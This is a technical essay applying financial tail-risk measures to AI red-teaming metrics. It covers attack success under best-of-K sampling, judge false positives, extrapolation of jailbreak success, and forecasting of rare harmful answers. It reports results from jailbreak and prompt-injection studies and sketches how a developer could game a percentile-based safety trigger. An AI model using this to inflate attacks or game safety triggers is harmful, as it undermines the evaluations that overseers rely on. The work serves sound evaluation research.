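Cont and colleagues also proved that a weighted average of quantiles is continuous in Lévy distance only if it puts no weight on quantiles arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%. VaR and ES are both such averages. VaR puts all the weight on one quantile, and ES spreads it evenly over the worst share a.

Mixing a tiny share ε of losses of size L into the data moves the distribution by at most ε, however large L is. But the quantiles in the top ε now equal L, so a measure that puts any weight on them rises without limit as L grows.

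But a weighted average of quantiles is subadditive only if the weight never falls as losses get worse. If such a weight is zero for the very worst losses, it must be zero everywhere, which is impossible for an average. So when losses have no upper limit, no measure of this kind can be both subadditive and robust in Hampel's sense.

Their repair is to average over a middle range of quantiles. The measure discards the worst share α₁ of losses and averages the rest of the worst share α₂:

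1/(α₂ − α₁) × ∫ VaRᵤ(X) du, for u from 1 − α₂ to 1 − α₁.

Trimmed ES is continuous, and because it doesn't depend on a single quantile as VaR does, a gap in the distribution cannot make it jump. It is not subadditive. Cont and colleagues also note a limitation that somewhat weakens the fix. If α₁, the share of worst losses discarded, is below 1/n, the estimate is indistinguishable from ordinary ES on a sample of n losses. With 1,000 scenarios, discarding the worst 0.01% leaves nine tenths of the largest loss's weight in place. The measure passes Hampel's test because the test concerns very large samples, but it offers almost no protection on this data set.

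They were willing to give up subadditivity and cited three lines of work in support. Daníelsson and colleagues found that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications. Ibragimov and Walden showed that diversification can increase tail risk when losses are extremely heavy-tailed, which makes subadditivity an unnatural requirement. Heyde and colleagues proposed requiring it only for portfolios whose losses rise and fall together.

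### Degrees of robustness

In *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle criticized Hampel's test instead. For any distribution of losses, however heavy its tail, there is another at an arbitrarily small Lévy distance whose losses all stay below some maximum. A measure that is continuous in this distance, as Hampel's test requires, must give the two distributions nearly the same score, so it is almost insensitive to the tail. They wrote after the financial crisis, when faulty assessments of the tail had led banks to underestimate their risk dramatically.

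Wang illustrates this with a sequence of positions that lose n² with probability 1/n and nothing otherwise. As n grows, the distribution approaches that of a position with no loss, so every measure that passes Hampel's test must approach zero, even though the expected loss, n, grows without limit. Wang thinks this may be reasonable for a bank's internal management, but less so for regulation.

Wang also gives the counterargument that nobody can estimate the probability of a 1-in-10,000 event accurately from data, so a measure that depends on that probability inherits the error. According to evidence given to the UK parliament in 2013, an outside adviser to the British bank HBOS suggested that a certain event might happen once in 100,000 years, the bank submitted an estimate of once in 10,000, and the event happened a year and a half later.

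The other complaint of Krätschmer and colleagues is that Hampel's test has only two outcomes. Calling both the ordinary mean and a much more volatile measure "not robust" hides the difference between them. They replace the distance with a finer one:

dₖ(F, G) = Prokhorov distance + |∫ ψₖ dF − ∫ ψₖ dG|, where ψₖ(x) = |x|ᵏ/k.

The added term compares the tails. A higher k gives large losses more weight, so two distributions must agree more closely in the tail to count as neighbours. A measure's index of qualitative robustness is 1/k, where k is the lowest value at which the measure becomes robust within families of distributions whose tails stay under common control. Measures that pass Hampel's original test have an infinite index. ES and the mean both have an index of 1, the highest possible for any convex measure, and all coherent measures are convex. A measure that adds the typical downward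 deviation, computed from squares, to the mean loss has an index of ½.

This answers the objection that ES is qualitatively unstable, but the index does not measure how far ES can move. It is 1 whether ES averages over the worst 10% of losses or the worst 0.001%. *Quantitative Statistical Robustness for Tail-Dependent Law Invariant Risk Measures* (Wang, Xu and Ma, 2021) derives explicit error bounds for measures of this type when the data contain noise. A basic bound for ES is that its values for two loss distributions differ by at most W/a, where W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions and a is the share of worst losses being averaged. This holds because the two values differ by at most the average absolute gap between the distributions' quantiles over that share, and the absolute gaps over all quantiles add up to W.

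### What happens when banks optimise

Cont and colleagues and their critics compared VaR and ES on the same portfolio. But once a regulator picks a measure, banks arrange their portfolios to score well on it. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018) studied stability when banks do this and reached the opposite ranking.

In their set-up, a bank uses a model X of the market to choose the position g(X) with the lowest measured risk among those that raise a required amount of money. The real market, Z, differs a little from the model. The bank holds g(Z), whose risk should be close to the calculated risk of g(X) if Z is close to X. If the two risks are not close, the bank's capital falls short of what its own rule requires.

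They worked through three versions of the problem. If positions have no limits, VaR has no optimum, because the bank can lower it indefinitely by concentrating ever larger losses in the share of cases that VaR excludes. If losses cannot exceed a maximum m, the best position for VaR loses m in the worst 1 − p of cases and a smaller constant amount in all the others. The solution is similar in the third version, where a position cannot lose more than the original asset. In each version, the optimiser places the jump in losses exactly at the quantile that defines VaR.

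Suppose a position loses $100 million with a modelled probability of exactly 1% and nothing otherwise. Its 99% VaR is zero, but if the true probability is 1.1%, VaR is $100 million. ES is $100 million in both cases. The positions that are optimal for ES are much the same, with a large loss in a few cases, but ES already includes that loss and hardly changes when the model is slightly wrong.

Embrechts and colleagues noted that the result for ES can fail if the model's errors are small only in Prokhorov distance and the true losses may have an infinite mean. They also examined a bank that prepares for the worst case among all models within ε of its own. In the one version they could solve, this made VaR robust by moving the jump a distance ε away from the quantile, but the rare, very large loss remained.

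Real banks held positions like this. Wang reports that the Swiss bank UBS increased its investment in top-rated tranches of repackaged debt more than tenfold between February 2006 and September 2007. Its risk systems treated the tranches as practically riskless, although they paid a premium.

An AI developer could do the same with a trigger based on the 95th percentile of success rates. In the 200-request example, training could make the model refuse 190 requests every time and leave ten that always succeed. The 95th percentile would then be zero, but one more request that always succeeds would raise it to 100%. The average over the worst 5% of requests would be 100% in both cases.

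### What the Basel Committee chose

The Basel Committee, then made up of banking supervisors from 27 jurisdictions, chose ES over VaR. It first proposed the change in *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012), and its 2013 paper of the same title set the level at 97.5%, in place of a 99% VaR. The committee's main reason was that VaR does not capture tail risk. It also found that the old rules had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk", the behaviour that Embrechts and colleagues later derived. It did not give subadditivity as a reason for the switch.

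The Committee also expected "generally more stable model output" from the change, and often less sensitivity to extreme outliers. This need not contradict Cont and colleagues, because the change replaced a 99% VaR with an ES at the lower level of 97.5%. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the required capital barely changes. On 1,000 scenarios, the ES averages the 25 largest losses, while the VaR rests on one. Lowering the level from 99% to 97.5% also cuts the slope of the influence function of ES from 100 to 40. A single extreme loss still moves ES more than VaR, but ordinary variation in results around the quantile may well move it less.

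The Committee also required banks to calibrate ES to the most severe 12-month period for their portfolio, in records going back at least to 2005, because estimates based on recent calm markets had left them short of capital in the crisis. According to the Risk.net guide, regulators wanted to keep VaR for one purpose, checking banks' models against actual results. This check is easy because it only requires counting the days on which losses exceeded VaR. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective since January 2023, retains the 97.5% level and requires banks to calculate ES daily.

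Insurers were less persuaded by ES. Wang counts five responses in favour of ES among 34 public responses to an international consultation on the same choice, with most of the rest preferring VaR. Insurers objected that ES is costly, needs too much data, and does not exist for some heavy-tailed risks. The EU's insurance rules use VaR, while Switzerland's use ES.

### Tail averages of scores between 0 and 1

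The proof that subadditivity and robustness conflict applies only to losses that can grow without limit. Success rates cannot exceed 1, so a simple bound replaces the proof for them.

Suppose a test has n results between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of the worst share a, that is, of the an highest results. If one result changes, the sum of the an highest changes by at most the same amount, and so by at most 1. If a share e of the results changes, the sum moves by at most en. Dividing by an gives the bound:

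|change in the tail average| ≤ e/a.

The same holds for whole distributions. The tail average of a distribution F on this scale equals

T(F) = ∫ min{(1 − F(x))/a, 1} dx, for x from 0 to 1.

Replacing a share e of the data changes 1 − F(x) by at most e at every x, so the integrand changes by at most e/a. Because the interval has length 1, the score also changes by at most e/a. No smaller bound holds, because if a test has no successes, changing a share e ≤ a of the results to 1 raises the score to exactly e/a.

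So for bounded scores the tail average is continuous, even in the demanding sense of Hampel's test. The finer distance of Krätschmer and colleagues, with k = 1, makes no difference here, because the mean of bounded scores is already continuous in Prokhorov distance. VaR can still jump at a gap in the results, even when scores are bounded. Wang remarks that in finance one would have to be very unlucky to hit such a gap, but test results have many gaps, and the 95th percentile in the 200-request example falls on one.

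When the share a is 1, the score is the mean. As a shrinks, the score approaches the maximum and the bound loosens. Once a is no larger than e, the bound allows the score to move across the whole scale. The table shows what happens in the example when one of the safe requests changes from never succeeding to always succeeding (e = 0.5%).

| Share averaged (a) | Number of requests | Score before | Score after | Largest possible move (e/a) |
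|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (mean) | 200 | 0.05% | 0.55% | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 40 | 0.25% | 2.75% | 2.5 points |
| 5% | 10 | 1% | 10.9% | 10 points |
| 0.5% (maximum) | 1 | 1% | 100% | 100 points |

The change could be a judge's error on one request, or the model may really have learned to help with one crime. The score depends only on the 200 numbers, so it moves equally far in both cases. Any method that reduces the effect of one faulty item therefore also reduces the effect of one real failure. This is clearest with the middle-range average, where testers discard the two highest requests and average the next eight. That score is 1% both before and after the change, whatever the cause. Someone has to look at the answers again to tell an error from a real danger.

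The bound helps testers choose a. If they think that up to 1% of the requests may be faulty in the same direction, an average over the worst 5% could be off by up to 20 percentage points, and an average over the worst 20% by up to 5. The bound also gives a minimum for the decision breakdown point, since moving a score from S to a cutoff c requires altering at least a share a × |c − S| of the results. If the cutoff is 10% and a model scores zero, four altered requests can cause a false alarm when a is 20%, and one can when a is 5%.

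### Limits of the analogy

A bank chooses its portfolio but not the losses the market produces, whereas AI testers write the test items themselves. "The worst 5%" therefore depends on which items they include. Adding 200 requests that the model always refuses would halve both this tail average and the mean, leaving only the maximum unchanged. The e/a bound does not protect against this, because half of the enlarged test is new. The Committee dealt with a similar weakness, banks' freedom to use calm years, by requiring a stress period. A tail average of AI results needs an equally firm rule about which items count.

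Items also tend to come in related groups. A tester may write ten variants of one attack, and a judge that mis-scores one answer will probably mis-score the other nine. One such mistake then adds ten items to the share e, enough to fill the worst 5% of a 200-item test.

Subadditivity carries over only in part. It concerns losses that add up in the same scenario, like those on two loans. When two sets of test items are pooled instead, the tail average of the pooled set can exceed the tail averages of both original sets. Suppose that in one set of 200 requests each succeeds half the time, while in another set of 200 five always succeed and the rest never do. The worst 5% average 50% in each set. In the pooled set of 400, the worst 20 are the five certain successes and fifteen requests at 50%, which average 62.5%. Subadditivity, the main theoretical argument for ES in banking, is therefore of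 little use for combining tests, but the arguments from tail risk and optimisation apply in full.

The limited range comes from a choice about what to record. A success rate counts a stolen password and a regional power cut as one success each. If testers weight results by the damage done, the bound becomes M × e/a, where M is the largest damage the scale allows. In a test with 200 scenarios and a maximum of $1 million, one faulty entry can change the average over the worst 5% by $100,000. If the maximum is $1 billion, the change can be $100 million. Without a maximum there is no bound, and the original conflict returns. Embrechts and colleagues mention operational risk at banks and the economics of climate change as fields where analysts take infinite-mean models seriously, and under such a model a tail average is also infinite. Capping the damage at $1 million restores the bound, but then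 an accident that costs $1 billion counts the same as one that costs $1 million.

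## Attack success counted as the best of many tries

When testers can try each request several times, the attack success rate counts a request as a success if any try succeeds. The rate takes the maximum over tries and then averages over requests, so it combines the least stable of the common aggregation rules with one of the most stable. The number of tries determines whether the rate behaves more like a maximum or an average.

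### Where the maximum goes

Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if try j at request i succeeds and 0 if it fails, with n requests and K tries at each. Two scores built from these marks are easy to confuse:

- best of K: (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ, the share of requests with at least one success;
- any success anywhere: maxᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ, which is 1 if a single try at a single request succeeds.

Changing one mark can reverse the any-success verdict, but it changes the best-of-K score by at most 1/n, where n is the number of requests. With 200 requests, that is half a percentage point. Adding requests makes the best-of-K score more stable because each request counts for less.

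Some researchers instead compute each attack method's average success rate over all requests and report the highest. Suppose one method works on 100 of the 200 requests and another works on the other 100. The best single method scores 50%, but if testers try both on every request, the best-of-2 score is 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-known studies use the label "Top-1" for both kinds of score. They also distinguish scores for methods tuned on the test requests from scores on new requests. Choosing the best method on the same requests that produce the published score tends to inflate that score.

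### How sensitivity grows with the number of tries

If each try at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the request counts with probability

g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

The slope of this curve is K(1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹, which equals K at p = 0. With 100 tries, a tiny rise in a request's success rate from zero therefore raises its contribution to the score by 100 times as much. The slope falls to about 37 at a success rate of 1% and to 0.6 at 5%.

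| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | above 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

A best-of-K score thus magnifies differences between nearly safe requests and hides differences between dangerous ones. With 100 tries, a request that succeeds 10% of the time gets almost the same score as one that succeeds 90% of the time. The score works roughly like a soft cutoff at a success rate of 1/K, where requests far below the cutoff count for almost nothing and requests far above it count in full.

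For a fixed K, the score is still continuous. If F is the distribution of success rates over requests, the expected score is the average of g(p) over F. Since the slope of g is at most K, moving F by a Wasserstein distance of W changes the score by at most K × W. Since g lies between 0 and 1, replacing a share ε of the requests changes the score by at most ε, whatever K is. Extra tries make the score more vulnerable to a slight drift across all requests, such as one caused by a small change in sampling settings, but not to a few bad requests.

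In the 200-request example, if each of the 190 safe requests actually succeeded once in 10,000 tries, the average over attempts would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points. The best-of-100 score would rise from 3.2% to 4.1%, and the best-of-10,000 score would rise from 5% to 65%.

As K grows without limit, g(p) approaches 0 if p is zero and 1 if p is positive. The score becomes the share of requests with a success rate above zero, which has the same discontinuity at zero as the any-success verdict. A success rate of one in a billion on every request would then give a score of 100%, although that rate is too low for any practical test to detect or for most attackers to notice.

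### Comparisons that mixed different numbers of tries

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model. One method scored 0.89 and the other 0.31. The higher score counted the best of 392 answers per request (8 under each of 49 sampling settings), while the lower score used a single answer. If all requests were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 1% per try would produce a best-of-392 score of 0.98, and 0.56% would be enough for 0.89. The method that scored 0.31 could therefore have been about 55 times as effective per try. A fairer test would have given both methods 392 tries.

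The original study also concluded that some sampling settings make the model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. For the 13B chat model, average single-try success stayed near 0.2 in most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, where word choice is most random. The best-of-49 score, however, rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures many requests succeeded less often, but fewer had a success rate of practically zero, and those are the requests to which a best-of-49 score is most sensitive. (On the smaller 7B chat model, single-try success rose more clearly with temperature too.)

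When the single-try average is 20%, the best-of-49 score can range from 20% to practically 100%. It is 20% if 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, and practically 100% if each request succeeds 20% of the time. For a given average, the best-of-K score is highest when all requests are equally vulnerable, because the curve g bends downwards.

Real tests fall between these extremes. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI coding agents, repeated each test case four times. The share of cases compromised at least once was 46.0% after one run, 51.0% after two, 53.4% after three and 55.0% after four. If every case had a 46% chance of compromise per run, the share after four runs would have been 91.5%. Most cases must therefore be compromised on nearly every run or almost none, and here using four tries instead of one makes little difference.

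Repeated tries can also make an attack method look better than it is. Chu and colleagues gave 17 methods about 50 tries per request but tried the unaltered requests only once. Those unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same 160 requests 50 tries each at a temperature of 2.0, the score rose to 0.83. The strongest of the 17 methods had scored 0.88, and most of the others less than 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A temperature of 2.0 is also far above normal settings and can produce garbled text, which some judges count as a success. Even so, the result shows that a method's best-of-50 score means little without a best-of-50 score for unaltered requests.

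### Judge errors under a maximum

Differences between judges grow as more answers are sampled per request. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers per request when they found an attack success rate on Llama 2 7B of 100% with one judge and 50% with another. A third scoring method, a trained classifier, gave 80%, and one of the researchers estimated the true figure at about 42% from an informal reading. With one answer per request, all three methods gave 0%, which would have suggested that the choice of judge didn't matter.

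The judge-error formula from Chouldechova and colleagues explains the growth. For a request with a true success rate of p, the judge marks each try as a success with probability q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. If the judge's errors are independent, the request counts as a success within K tries with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. False positives therefore accumulate over repeated tries along the same steep curve as real successes.

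This is why a false positive rate of 0.1% roughly quadruples the best-of-100 score in the 200-request example. A safe request now counts with probability 9.5% and a weak one with probability 67%, so the score is

0.95 × 9.5% + 0.05 × 67% ≈ 12.4%,

instead of 3.2%. On average, about 25 requests count as broken, and 18 of them are safe.

Missed successes distort the score less than false ones do. Missing half of all real successes has the same effect as halving each request's success rate, which lowers the example's best-of-100 score from 3.2% to 2.0%. With 500 tries, the loss shrinks to 0.4 points (4.6% instead of 5.0%), because a weak request then succeeds about five times and the judge usually catches at least one success. However, more tries also produce more false successes.

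A perfectly safe model scores 1 − (1 − FPR)ᴷ, where FPR is the judge's false positive rate and K is the number of tries. The table of success rates above therefore also gives this model's scores if the first column is read as the FPR. To keep the score below 1% with 100 tries, the judge must wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,000 harmless answers.

Measured error rates are much higher. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers, one of 400 and one of 330. The most accurate judge, JADES, had a false positive rate of 5.8% on the first set and 3.9% on the second. JADES's developers also built the first set, which may have helped it there. If a judge made independent errors at a rate of 3.9%, a perfectly safe model would score 33% with 10 tries and 98% with 100.

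Actual best-of-K scores are probably less distorted than that, for two reasons. The 330 answers include no outright refusals, which are the easiest to judge and the most common from a safe model. Errors also tend to cluster on the same requests. If all of a judge's mistakes fell on the same 3.9% of requests, the false score would stay at 3.9% however many tries the testers made. Anyone reporting a judge's error rate should therefore measure it on the kind of answers the test produces and show how the errors are spread over requests.

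Heavy sampling makes the problem worse by selecting for answers that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers to harmful requests, produced with several attack methods. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four automated judges agreed with the human labels little more often than chance. People labelled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the easy refusals, so the result does not show that judges are useless in general. But a best-of-K score depends on these answers, because it counts a request as a success as soon as the judge marks one of its answers as harmful.

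In one of the study's comparisons, a method that makes up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest attack success rate. When the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its marked successes that people confirmed, that method fell to last place. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

### Predicting the score at large K

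Testing every request thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* presents SABER, a method that predicts the score for many tries from a much smaller test.

SABER relies on a regularity in how attack success grows. A single request's chance of surviving K tries, (1 − p)ᴷ, shrinks exponentially. The average over many requests often shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to a power of K. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace this to the requests with the lowest success rates. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. If success rates have density f(p), the share of requests without a success after K tries is

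U(K) = ∫ (1 − p)ᴷ f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1.

When K is large, only requests with p around 1/K or lower still contribute, because the rest have almost certainly succeeded by then. Substituting z = pK turns (1 − z/K)ᴷ into approximately e⁻ᶻ. If f(p) is close to c × p^(α−1) near zero, the integral becomes

U(K) ≈ c × Γ(α) × K^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions. If the score follows such a power law, the density near zero must have this form.

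SABER assumes that success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. This gives

score at K tries ≈ 1 − C × K^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

The parameter α sets how fast attack success grows with the number of tries. Making ten times as many tries divides the share of unbroken requests by 10^α, which is 10 if α = 1 but only 1.4 if α = 0.16. A low α means that many requests have success rates very close to zero.

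Testers first make k tries at each request, say 100, and fit α and β to the number of successes. In the version that usually worked best, they then start from the score Sₖ that they actually observed and use only α to extrapolate:

predicted score at K tries = 1 − (1 − Sₖ) × (k/K)^α.

If 80% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.5, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.5, or about 94%.

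The researchers tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 tries per request to establish the true scores, then predicted the score at 1,000 tries from samples of 100. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, was off by 12.04 points. That method treats a request with no success in 100 tries as one that can never succeed, whereas SABER allows for a success rate too low to show up in 100 tries.

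The fitted parameters also explain why which of two attack methods is more dangerous can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had the higher single-try score, but Text Augmentation scored higher when each method had 15 tries. With one of the judges, the fitted values of α were 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for Text Augmentation. Together with β, they imply single-try scores of about 27% and 15%. At 1,000 tries, the measured scores were 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for Text Augmentation, so defenders who ranked the methods by single tries would have prioritized the one that succeeded less often at 1,000.

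### What the prediction leaves open

SABER's estimates were too low in 9 of the 12 main comparisons, by as much as 6 points, and too high in only 2. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a score that triggers safeguards. The Beta distribution passed the paper's goodness-of-fit check in 9 of the 12 combinations. The other three had borderline results or too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1.

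A Beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted score always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. If a share π of the requests can never succeed, the true limit is 1 − π. The paper provides a variant for this case, but the data may not show which version is right because, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, a test cannot measure success rates below one over the number of samples. In the 200-request example, 95% of requests never succeed, so the score levels off at 5%, but a standard Beta fit would predict that it keeps climbing. The discontinuity at zero therefore also affects the choice between the two models.

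SABER predicts what the judge will mark as a success, which may differ from real harm. The paper's "true" scores at 1,000 tries come from the same judges as its predictions, so agreement between them doesn't show whether the judges produce false positives. For Text Augmentation against Llama 3.1 8B, the score at 1,000 tries was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other, with α at 0.81 and 0.54. If a judge occasionally mistakes refusals for successes, every request appears to have a small success rate, which SABER then extrapolates to a large score.

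The same formula can estimate how many tries an attacker needs to succeed on a given share of requests. In three examples with a target of 95%, the attacker needed 484, 320 and 223 tries, and SABER predicted 466, 382 and 197. Each prediction was within 20% of the real number, but α was above 0.6 in all three cases. The formula raises a ratio to the power 1/α, so when α is small, small errors in the fitted values change the estimate a lot. With the values fitted for ADV-LLM, where α is 0.16, reaching 95% would take about 20 million tries. If α were 0.20 and C stayed the same, it would take about 700,000.

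### Why many tries are worth counting

Real attackers try repeatedly, so scoring a single try would remove this sensitivity but be unrealistic. In the prompt injection contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams that eventually got past a defence first made an average of 89 failed submissions against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as a detector. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, and a few very persistent teams raise them, but they still show that some people will make hundreds of attempts at one target.

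Attackers can also use each failure to improve the next attempt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents for prompt injection on 1,024 tasks. The original attack texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise the text after each failure, success rose to between 31% and 95%.

| Agent | Original attack text | Up to 64 attempts with revisions |
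|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |

On the original texts, GPT-5.5 looks about four times as safe as Sonnet 5, but after revisions the attacker succeeds against GPT-5.5 twice as often as against Sonnet 5. A single-try score can therefore be perfectly stable and still rank the agents in the wrong order when an attacker keeps trying.

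The GPT-5.5 result also shows a limit of the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With an average success rate of 0.49%, 64 independent tries per task could succeed on at most 27% of tasks, and only if all tasks were equally vulnerable. The attacker reached 65%, so revising the text must have made later attempts more likely to succeed. A prediction based on repeated use of the original text, including one from SABER, would not have accounted for this increase.

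The realistic number of tries depends on how the attacker gets access to the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending harmful material to commercial models often led to account suspensions, which limit how long an attacker can continue. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware faces no such limit. A trigger for a hosted service could therefore reasonably use a smaller K than one for a model whose weights anyone can download.

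### What a fixed number of tries does and does not repair

If a policy fixes and publishes the number of tries, K, a developer can no longer lower the score by cutting the tries from 100 to 50. The score is also continuous, its slope is at most K, and readers can compare two models tested in the same way.

Testers can make the score more stable still by making more than K tries at each request. If they make 100 tries at a request and one succeeds, a random selection of 10 tries includes that success 10% of the time, so the request adds 0.1 to the count for a best-of-10 score instead of 0 or 1. With 200 requests, regrading that success as a failure lowers the score by 0.05 percentage points. If the testers had made only 10 tries, the same change would lower the score by 0.5 percentage points.

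But stating the number of tries doesn't define what counts as one. On the open model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack method that could draw up to 25 answers per request with one that drew a single answer. The first scored 64% and the second 32%. When both could draw at most five answers, the first method's score fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The change also cut the first method's separate searches from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Methods that draw the same number of answers can also differ in effort, since some use other models to prepare each attempt. A policy would have to specify whether attackers may learn between tries, which sampling settings apply and how much outside computation counts.

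Reporting success at a single K also leaves out what happens at other values. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tries, which would show a crossing like the one between ADV-LLM and Text Augmentation. Even two points on such a curve help. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports both the average over three runs and the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of them. Both measures show that placing a model inside a scientific agent made it much less safe, but they differ on the size of the effect.

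A curve still cannot separate real successes from judge errors. If the judge has a false positive rate of 0.1%, a safe model produces the same curve as a model that answers every request harmfully once in 1,000 tries. If a policy sets its cutoff at 3% with 100 tries, a false positive rate of 0.03% is enough to bring a safe model to the cutoff. None of the judges that Mu tested came close to that rate on either set of answers. Unless testers correct the score for such errors, someone has to reread the marked successes before the trigger takes effect. In the 200-request example with a 0.1% false positive rate, that means rereading about 30 of 20,000 answers.

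## Estimating rare failures from samples that contain few or none

Rereading the marked successes is only possible if a test produced some. For the most serious kinds of harm testers often find none, and users will still send the model far more requests than the testers tried. Someone then has to estimate how common, or how bad, the unseen failures are. (A failure here is a harmful answer, which counts as a success for an attacker.)

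### Why the worst test result is too low

Suppose testers draw m requests at random and users later send n more of the same kind. Each of the m + n requests is equally likely to be the one with the highest failure probability, so that request appears in deployment rather than in the test with probability n/(m + n). For 1,000 test requests and a million in deployment, this is 99.9%, so the highest failure probability in the test is almost always lower than the highest in deployment.

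More testing helps, but users send far more prompts than testers can try. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that complies with one harmful prompt in a hundred million. Testers who tried a million prompts would most likely see no failures, but ten billion prompts from users would produce about a hundred.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest values

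*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-step method to estimate the worst case from requests on which the model nearly always behaves well.

1. For each test request, estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour. If the model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, p is 0.1%, although a single try would almost certainly look safe.
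2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% become −1.93, −1.53, −0.83 and 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where S equals 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability. The result is the forecast for the most dangerous of n requests.

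The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many values follows one of three families of distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel family, ln S is nearly straight far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues expect their scores to belong to this family, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

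To test the method, they had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely four Claude models were to answer with one particular harmful sentence. Samples of 100 to 1,000 requests were the test sets, and separate samples of 10,000 to 90,000 stood in for deployment. For comparison, they used a log-normal fit, which puts a normal curve through the scores of all the test requests instead of a line through the top ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

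| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a given probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in deployment (1,000 test requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, which is large for a number meant to trigger a commitment. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The log-normal fit was too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. Going from 100 to 1,000 test requests cut the line's error by 0.68 but the log-normal fit's by only 0.08, so the log-normal fit's main problem seems to be its shape rather than a lack of data. The fit depends mostly on the many requests the model handles safely.

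The method did better in a smaller but more realistic experiment, where a failure was any answer by Claude 3.5 Haiku that contained a key piece of information. Its average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for using the highest failure probability in the test as the forecast. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method's forecast was off by 16 percentage points and the test maximum by 57. The method correctly predicted the crossing in 75% of these cases.

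This version can use only requests with at least one failure in their samples, because an estimated p of zero has no finite score. Fitting the line takes ten such requests, so when 100 answers per request yielded fewer than ten, the researchers sampled 500 per request.

### How far one request can move the forecast

A line through ten points can tilt a lot when one of them changes, and the forecast lies far beyond the last point. Suppose a test has 1,000 requests, and the eleven highest elicitation probabilities are 5%, 1%, 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.35%, 0.3%, 0.25%, 0.2% and 0.18%. The table shows the forecasts for the original data and after two changes. (The i-th highest of m scores has an estimated S of i/(m + 1), the convention that Schwarzer and Niekum infer from the original paper.)

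| Data | Highest in the test | Forecast for 100,000 requests | Forecast for 1 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 44% | 66% |
| Highest request removed | 1% | 11% | 20% |
| Next nine requests all rise to 2% | 5% | 24% | 37% |

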